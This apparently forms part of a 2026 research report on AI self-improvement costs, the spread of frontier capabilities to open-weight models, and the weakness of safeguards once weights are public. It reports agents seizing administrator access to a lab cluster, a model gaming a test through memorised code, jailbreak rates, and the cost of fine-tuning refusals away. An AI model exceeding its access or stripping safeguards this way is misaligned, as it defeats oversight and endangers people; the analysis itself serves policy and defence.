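No ordinary individual can afford to train a frontier successor. Training one on 50,000 cards for 60 days would take 72 million card-hours, or $216 million at the assumed price of $3 per card-hour. Someone who rented eight cards would need about a thousand years to do the same computation. A well-paid programmer could afford the other three, though a company that hosts a model can cut off a customer.

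### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) multiplied by the bits used per parameter and divided by 8.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A typical data-centre card has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 18 cards.

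In practice the model needs more. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out graphics cards, puts the model's size at about 1.56 terabytes, which would take 20 cards. Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which adds a shared scaling factor for each block of weights. The cards also need working memory for the text being processed. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, one user estimated that the model would need about 21 of Nvidia's H100 cards.

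An H100 costs more than $25,000, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so 21 of them would cost over half a million dollars. Renting them would cost $63 an hour at the assumed price, or about $1,500 a day. Newer cards have more memory, and the rental company Vast.ai notes in *Kimi K3* that a single machine with eight Nvidia B300s can run the model. Many people could afford to rent such a machine for a weekend, but few could afford to rent one all year.

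Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to process each token, a fragment of text. It has 896 groups of weights called "experts" and uses 16 of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites Mixtral, an older model that needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model but only the computation of a 13-billion-parameter one.

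Ordinary computer memory is much cheaper than memory on graphics cards. Another Hugging Face post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes running the model mainly on a second-hand server with 16 channels of ordinary memory. This would be slow, because the machine has to read about 52 gigabytes of weights for every token and the memory delivers at most about 410 gigabytes a second. A single agent could therefore produce at most about eight tokens a second, and a million tokens would take it 35 hours. That might be enough for a patient user asking questions, but it is far too slow to run a team of AI researchers.

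### What fits on one consumer card

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 20 gigabytes and leave 12 for working memory. Epoch AI estimated that anyone with one of these cards, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 53 on a combined index of benchmarks, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from the previous December.

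Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the true delay may be somewhat longer. Its comparison also ends in August 2025, and more recent estimates are less optimistic. AI Engineer (2026) reports a forecast by Ahmad Osman, a conference speaker, that a model running on one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from 2026, by late 2027. He expected this to take about 18 months and called the estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 was not the best model in the world, so the delay behind the frontier would be longer still.

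The investor Tunguz claims that a free Google model small enough for a phone matched OpenAI's GPT-4o after 23 months. He compared the two models on a test of short programming problems, so the result is weak evidence that the phone model could do the long, complicated work of an AI researcher.

### An agent that rewrote its own tools

In theory, a Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Their system then went through 80 rounds.

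1. The system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studied records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposed a new feature.
3. It wrote the feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

Only about half of the new agents could still edit code. The model's weights never changed, and neither did the rules for picking agents.

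The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, up from 20 per cent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The successful changes, which a human engineer might have made, let the agents view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

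Most of the SWE-bench gain did not depend on self-improvement. In a comparison run, the original agent made every modification, so better agents could not help make the next ones, and the score still reached 39 per cent. Self-improvement therefore seems to have added about 11 of the 30 points gained. This figure is rough because Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system's run only on Polyglot.

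They also tested whether the new tools would help other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5 per cent, against 19 per cent for the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 36.8 per cent, against 35.6 per cent for the original. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result looks more like evidence against that. The Polyglot agent had evolved using o3-mini, a weaker model on this test, and its new features may have made up for weaknesses that Claude didn't have.

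A human-built agent, OpenHands, scored 51 per cent on the same SWE-bench tasks. Two weeks of automated modification had therefore produced an agent roughly as good as publicly available human-built ones, though not as good as the best private systems. Nobody knows whether a longer run would have improved it further.

More recent systems search in other ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes account of how productive all of an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents has improved in more than one field and can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. That procedure was one of the fixed parts of the earlier design. But however good its tools are, an agent whose weights stay the same still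 depends on what its model can work out.

### Automated research on small models

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a program called autoresearch. It gives an AI agent the code for training a small language model and lets it experiment. According to VentureBeat, the agent changes the code, trains the model for about five minutes on one graphics card, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text. The agent completed 126 experiments in one night.

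A two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model and sped up its training by 11 per cent. According to Garry's List, the agent kept 29 changes from 276 experiments in another run on eight H100s. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried the program on company data and reported a 19 per cent improvement after 37 experiments overnight.

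Experiments on this scale are cheap. At five minutes each, 700 of them take about 58 card-hours, or $175 at the assumed price, plus the agent's fees. But the resulting savings are small in absolute terms. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the record for training a GPT-2-level model with Karpathy's code before autoresearch was 2.02 hours, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Cutting that time by 11 per cent would save about 13 minutes.

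Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older set of methods for automatically tuning a model's design and training. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He seems right. But as Kahn points out, the agent was working on a different and much smaller model. This matters more for self-improvement, because a cheaper GPT-2 does not make the agent any better at research.

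To complete the loop, somebody would have to use the discoveries to train a model at least as capable as the agent. Karpathy expects the big laboratories to do this by having swarms of agents tune small models, then trying the best ideas at increasing scales. He calls this "just engineering", but an individual would run out of money after the first few steps.

Even on small models, gains can become harder to find. In early 2024, training the smallest version of GPT-2 to a set standard took 45 minutes on eight H100s. Programmers had cut this to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October, according to Metacritic Capital's *Recursive self-improvement*. Training became about fifteen times faster in the first year, but the next nine months cut the remaining time by less than a quarter. The gains made by METR's agents on a similar task also levelled off after a few thousand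 dollars of spending per run. However, both cases involve one small model and one fixed goal, and AI research as a whole has many more things left to try.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning could in principle improve the agent that does the research, because it changes the weights. It usually needs far more memory than running the model. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also has to store corrections to the weights and a record of past corrections. A 32-billion-parameter model would need 512 gigabytes, or seven 80-gigabyte cards. Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or 560 cards, which would cost about $40,000 a day. Another method trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which takes little more memory than running the model.

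Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce large gains. In Epoch's comparison, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. A Qwen model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1 model, scored 62 per cent. This worked because a stronger model already existed to learn from. Somebody who distils a frontier model can get closer to it, but needs another source of improvement to overtake it.

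One such source is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. This is probably an individual's most realistic way to make a model improve itself, because it doesn't require a better teacher. It requires enough computing power for many attempts at each task and a supply of tasks that the model can solve only some of the time. The person would also have to show that the model had improved at AI research and not just at the practice tasks.

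### The two effects of falling costs

All these costs are falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Training costs are falling at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. If that continued, matching a model that costs $216 million to train today would cost $1 million in three years, even if hardware got no cheaper.

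*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this would not simply give small developers the lead. It treats a model's performance as the result of two conversions. Money buys computation at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and computation produces performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. Improvements in both rates have two effects.

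- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, so those who spend the most can reach further than before.

The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of data that training requires.

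Suppose an individual spends $20,000 on training and a laboratory spends $200 million, 10,000 times as much. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the individual can match the laboratory's current model in just over five years. By then the laboratory's training is also 10,000 times more efficient, so with the same $200 million it keeps the same proportional lead.

The gap may widen, because the largest developers keep buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the laboratory's compute grew at that rate and the individual's stayed the same, the laboratory would have about a million times as much after five years. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers also keep some of their best methods secret.

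Small developers can catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending now gains almost nothing. General AI capability shows no sign of such a ceiling so far. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The laboratories' lead is only partly reassuring. If a certain level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the access effect will eventually bring it within reach of individuals, however far ahead the laboratories are. The laboratories may use the time before then, and their better models, to build defences, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Publishing weights can also eliminate most of that delay. According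 to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

### Whether one person could start a runaway loop

To start a runaway loop, one person would have to be able to afford every round of improvement. The main obstacle is experimental compute, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the possible bottlenecks. With eight rented cards, a person could run about 2,300 five-minute experiments a day, but might never learn which of the resulting ideas work in a large model. Testing one promising idea at 1 per cent of the scale of the frontier run described earlier would take 720,000 card-hours, which would cost about $2.2 million or keep the eight cards busy for ten years.

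A laboratory can use the same kinds of agents as an individual and has thousands of times more compute to test what they find. If a self-improvement loop could accelerate on its own with eight cards, a laboratory would probably have started one first. This is good evidence that an individual could not do it today with well-known methods, but weaker evidence about unusual methods, which laboratories may not have tried.

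The argument also assumes that the laboratories keep developing AI. If governments enforced a long pause on the largest developers, individuals would still benefit from cheaper hardware and any weights already public. The laboratories' lead would shrink, and an amateur would be more likely to find something they had missed. A pause lasting years would therefore have to cover small-scale research too, or at least monitor it.

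It would be difficult to detect individuals running a self-improving system. In simulations, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months. But its method relies on benchmark scores, which someone working in private has no reason to publish.

### Ways around the compute limit

The strongest reply is that a person might steal the compute, or might not need much of it. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters in July 2026, so a capable enough system might take computing power that its owner can't afford. A thief with access to 10,000 cards would have 240,000 card-hours a day and could finish the $2.2 million test in three days. Training a frontier model would take about ten months, and the cards' owner would be very likely to notice.

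Volunteers could also pool their hardware, which would suit small experiments because each card can work alone and report its result. Karpathy wants autoresearch to develop in this direction, with agents working together like "a research community". Pooling is much less suitable for training one large model, because the cards have to keep exchanging updates. Sending 16 gigabytes of weights over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 21 minutes, while an RTX 5090 can read them from its own memory in about a hundredth of a second. Methods that exchange updates less often reduce the problem but don't remove it.

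Cheap rented agents will help individuals too. If prices keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, work that cost $22,000 could cost between $220 and $880 two years later. One person would then have the labour of a large research team, but would still have to pay for the experiments. Cheaper agents would make a big difference only if they were also good enough at judging ideas to need far fewer experiments.

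A breakthrough that needs little compute is the hardest possibility to dismiss. A method that made training a thousand times cheaper would cut the cost of the $216 million run to $216,000, and an effect that large might show up in small experiments. Past progress is only moderately reassuring. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 came from many separate improvements over seven years, and Karpathy's 20 changes together gave an improvement of only 11 per cent. Some of the most valuable methods may also work only in large models, where an individual could not discover them.

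Laboratories could use the same breakthrough with far more compute once they learned of it. The discoverer would have a head start only while the method stayed secret and nobody else found it. The danger would depend on how far one person could get in that time, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

An individual could also get a self-improved model without running the loop that produced it. If a laboratory's models improve themselves and somebody publishes or steals the weights, the individual needs only enough hardware to run the resulting model.

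## How fast capabilities spread beyond the first developer

Even if nobody publishes or steals a model's weights, rivals can often reproduce its capabilities. How quickly they do so determines how much time anyone gains by keeping a model private. In 2026 the best open-weight models matched closed models that were roughly three to seven months older, depending on the test.

### How a capability reaches others

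| Route | What the recipient needs | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Chips, data, skilled staff and money for full training | A comparable model, owned outright |
| Published methods | The same, but with fewer failed experiments | A recipe, without a trained model |
| Staff movement | A job offer that a rival's employee accepts, and chips to use what they know | Knowledge of what worked and what failed |
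| Distillation | Many outputs from a stronger model, and a fairly good model to train on them | Much of the stronger model's skill at the kinds of task sampled |
| Theft of weights | A way into the developer's systems, and a way to get a very large file out | The complete model, without the cost of training it |
| Open release | An internet connection and enough hardware | The complete model, legally |

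Independent development is the slowest and most expensive way for capabilities to spread, but no security measure can prevent it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted technology executive Pukar Hamal, who argued that China lacks the advanced chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. The Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) is evidence against the strong version of this claim. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at only $105 million, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

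Rivals rarely start from nothing, because they know from the first developer's success that the goal is achievable and they can read the field's papers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a machine-learning benchmark, shows that rivals now catch up faster. It found that Meta's open-weight Llama-3-405B took more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4. DeepSeek published a capable open reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed its first one in September 2024.

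Employees who change jobs bring a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and that is hard to learn from a paper. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, for example. Nobody has a good measure of how much these moves speed the spread of capabilities, but they help most when the new employer already has plenty of computing power.

A rival may not need a new pre-training run to make its model more capable. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so other developers with enough computing power could have tried similar training.

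### The dispute over distillation

When a developer sells access to a closed model, rivals can buy the outputs they would need to distil it. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training. Anthropic later made an allegation against Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Alibaba denied it.

Anthropic can see how accounts were registered and what they asked for, so it is well placed to detect a coordinated campaign. But outsiders cannot check its records, and it has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors. Alibaba has an equally obvious interest in denying the charge. Distillation is a standard technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about whether a rival took the outputs without permission and how much it gained.

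The number of accounts is weak evidence of how much the rival gained from Claude's outputs. To measure the gain, an investigator would need to see the rival's training data or compare its model with one trained without those outputs. Suspicion about particular models is even weaker evidence. thenote.app's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios story, reports that researchers suggested Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation could explain rapid progress, but so could better training methods.

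GLM-5.3's test results suggest that a rival can approach a model's level on an important task without access to that model, which limits what preventing distillation can achieve. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on ExploitBench almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic had made Mythos Preview available only to selected partners, so Z.ai would have struggled to collect many of its outputs. Z.ai could still have learned from other strong models on public sale, so the results don't settle whether it used distillation.

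### Stealing the weights

A successful theft would reduce the delay to almost nothing. The thief would have good reason to hide it, so it might not show up in measurements of how far behind rivals are.

The size of a large model's weights helps defenders somewhat, because it slows theft. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each. Copying a model of that size would take about three hours and twenty minutes at 1 gigabit a second, but 139 days if the developer limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second. Under that limit, a thief who first compressed the weights to 4 bits each would still need about five weeks.

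Such a limit is hard to apply to a model in commercial use. The computers that serve customers have to hold the weights in memory and constantly send out answers, and researchers need copies for their experiments. Encrypting the stored file doesn't by itself protect the copy in use, and an employee may already have legitimate access to it.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights in December 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have taken over one of the company's research clusters, and Anthropic has found thousands of problems in its internal systems. These events don't show that anyone stole weights, but they suggest that laboratories cannot assume their internal systems are secure.

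### Measuring the open-weight lag

Evaluators usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the earliest closed model that scored about as well, and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this method to hacking skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some for a technically minded beginner and some for an expert with over ten years' experience. It also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

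GLM-5.2 performed about as well as four-month-old closed models on the short tasks, and as well as one nearly seven months old on the simulated network. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The newer range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore longer than seven months.

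CAISI combined many benchmarks using a method from school testing, in which each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten, raising a 50 per cent chance to about 91 per cent. The scale lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it gives each model a single capability score, so strength in mathematics can hide weakness in programming. CAISI reduced this problem for hacking by scoring it separately.

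*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) provides a third comparison, based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks. Together, these evaluations give five estimates of GLM-5.2's lag, from 3.4 to almost 7 months.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
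| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined hacking score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Epoch AI found that a series of open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. An earlier version of its comparison put the lag at three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. These figures are a reason to doubt that the lag is steadily shrinking, even though the lag measured by AISI fell.

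All these comparisons use release dates, so they leave out models that developers keep for internal use, such as Anthropic's three unreleased ones. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore probably longer than the lag behind the best released model.

### Why the choice of test matters

Easy tests make models look closer in ability than they are, because the models all score near the maximum. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1.

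Private tests also make it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test, deliberately or not. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Even within hacking, whether a lag appears can depend on which skill is tested. By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.6 on the CyberGym test. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 per cent against Sol's 76.5.

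Memorised code can also inflate a model's score. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change, but its memory would not help it find a flaw that had always been there. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation distorts the scores of both open and closed models and does not necessarily shrink the gap between them.

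### What a lag in months leaves out

The lag measures how long open-weight models take to reach a given level of capability, but not how dangerous that level is. Being four months behind a model that can barely write a program is harmless, but the same lag behind a model that can shut down a power grid would be an emergency.

A model can trail well behind the frontier and still pass a worrying threshold. In a joint UK AISI / CAISI evaluation, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this is stronger evidence of danger to small, poorly protected companies than to well-defended ones.

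The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking tasks. Lyptus found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, so they can do tasks about half as long. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would become dangerous faster, but they could do tasks only a quarter as long as the best closed models could.

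There is also less evidence outside hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on biology tasks as well. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its tests.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from commercial release and instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access so they could find flaws in important software (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic considered Mythos the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. In the same month, AISI saw a similarly large jump in hacking ability in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public.

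In June, Anthropic suspended access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* attributes the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 to Washington's decision to block foreign access. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, within days of the suspension. The suspension gave customers a reason to consider a model that no foreign government could switch off, though it came too late to affect how Z.ai built GLM-5.2.

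Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. It published them in late August, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model card's latest count was about 410,000 downloads in a month, including those by automated systems.

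On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". This describes the ExploitBench results reasonably well, but hacking in general less well. If Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

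### How much time withholding bought

Anthropic's decision therefore gave defenders a little under five months before an open-weight model performed comparably on one demanding test, and probably more than six months on Epoch AI's broader measure. Epoch had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so the same decision about a model closer to the trend might have given them less time.

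These figures compare withholding the model with publishing its weights. Anthropic could also have sold access to Mythos Preview through a service with safeguards, and rivals would still have needed time to build an open-weight equivalent. Compared with that option, withholding the model mainly prevented customers from getting around the safeguards and rivals from collecting its outputs. Nobody has measured how much longer withholding the model delayed GLM-5.3 than selling access would have, if at all.

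Project Glasswing's participants used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is a substantial result, but it protects users only once the flaws are repaired and they install the repairs. Z.ai also argued, according to Baptista and Chen, that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few companies.

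A published fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, so a head start of several months is useful to their developers, but it is much less useful for equipment that its owners update once a year or never.

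## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

By the time GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks, anyone could download it. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview and for what, but Z.ai had no such control over copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines. Most safeguards on a closed model run on the developer's computers, outside the weights, so releasing the weights does not include them.

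### Which safeguards survive publication

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | Still present, until somebody alters the weights |
| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | The user can leave the software out |
| Monitoring | Staff look for patterns across requests and accounts | The developer sees nothing |
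| Bans | The developer closes an account | There is no account to close |
| Patches | A repair reaches every user at once | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Once a model's weights are public, the only safeguards that remain are the refusals trained into it, and users can remove those. The US standards institute NIST evaluated GLM-5.2 and found that it might resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

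*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares how OpenAI could respond to problems in its closed and open-weight models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

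A closed developer can also withdraw a model quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the US government's order, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

Safeguards can still protect a published model if the people running it want them. Many users reach open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban accounts just as a closed developer does. The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A school could put it in front of a downloaded chatbot, but it would not stop attackers, because they would not install it.

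### What it costs to remove refusals

Anthropic measured the time and money needed to remove GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights: about 2,200 hours of graphics-card time and about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Eight rented cards could do it in under 12 days. The altered model refused about 2, 3 and 12 per cent of requests on three standard sets of harmful requests. It did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and scored a few per cent lower on some hacking tests.

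Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because anyone can then copy the altered model. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards. Almost a year later, CBS News searched for just one of Casper's two terms and found more than 8,000. These search results may include many small models and near-duplicates, and some makers want the models for legitimate security testing. The counts show that removing refusals is routine, but they don't measure how much harm has followed.

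The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* objects that running the altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. A home computer would not be enough, but the hardware can be rented. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights would fit on five 80-gigabyte cards, which rent for $15 an hour at the price assumed earlier. Longer tasks would need somewhat more memory.

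Many attackers would not need to alter the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and none of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The 100 per cent figure is for an altered version of GLM-5.3, so it is not a fair comparison with Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot change. The highest figure for GLM-5.3 as released was 92 per cent. Anthropic ran these tests and competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but independent testers have also found the model's safeguards weak. Pogorelec reports that the released model refused nothing in Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios.

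This seems to conflict with Tom's Hardware's report that the unaltered GLM-5.3 refuses about as often as Anthropic's models. The results probably differ because the standard tests contain plainly harmful requests, while Irregular set long technical tasks that resemble ordinary security work. A model can therefore score well on the standard tests and still help with attacks.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

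Removing refusals works so well because the model still contains the dangerous information. A developer can avoid this by deleting dangerous documents from the pre-training data. Fine-tuning then has to teach the model the subject from scratch, which takes far more examples than removing refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers at Oxford, the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute did the work, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025). The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The best earlier methods, which try to protect a model after pre-training, withstood less than a tenth as much. The researchers found no loss in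 unrelated abilities.

These results are the best so far for any protection built into the weights, but the attack needed little computing power. At the usual estimate of about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, it takes roughly 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one data-centre card can do in less than a day for under $75. Finding the text would probably be harder, since 300 million tokens would fill about 3,000 long books. A well-funded group could collect more text and train for longer. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome.

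Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. A model could therefore get worse at legitimate biology while its unrelated abilities stay the same. A developer may also discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering has been effective for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, or for some niche scientific topics. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers disclose too little about their filtering for anyone to say why. Hacking may be the hardest case, because repairing software and attacking it require much of the same knowledge. Filtering, the method with the strongest evidence, may therefore do little to limit the hacking ability that made GLM-5.3 worrying.

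### Training a finished model to resist tampering

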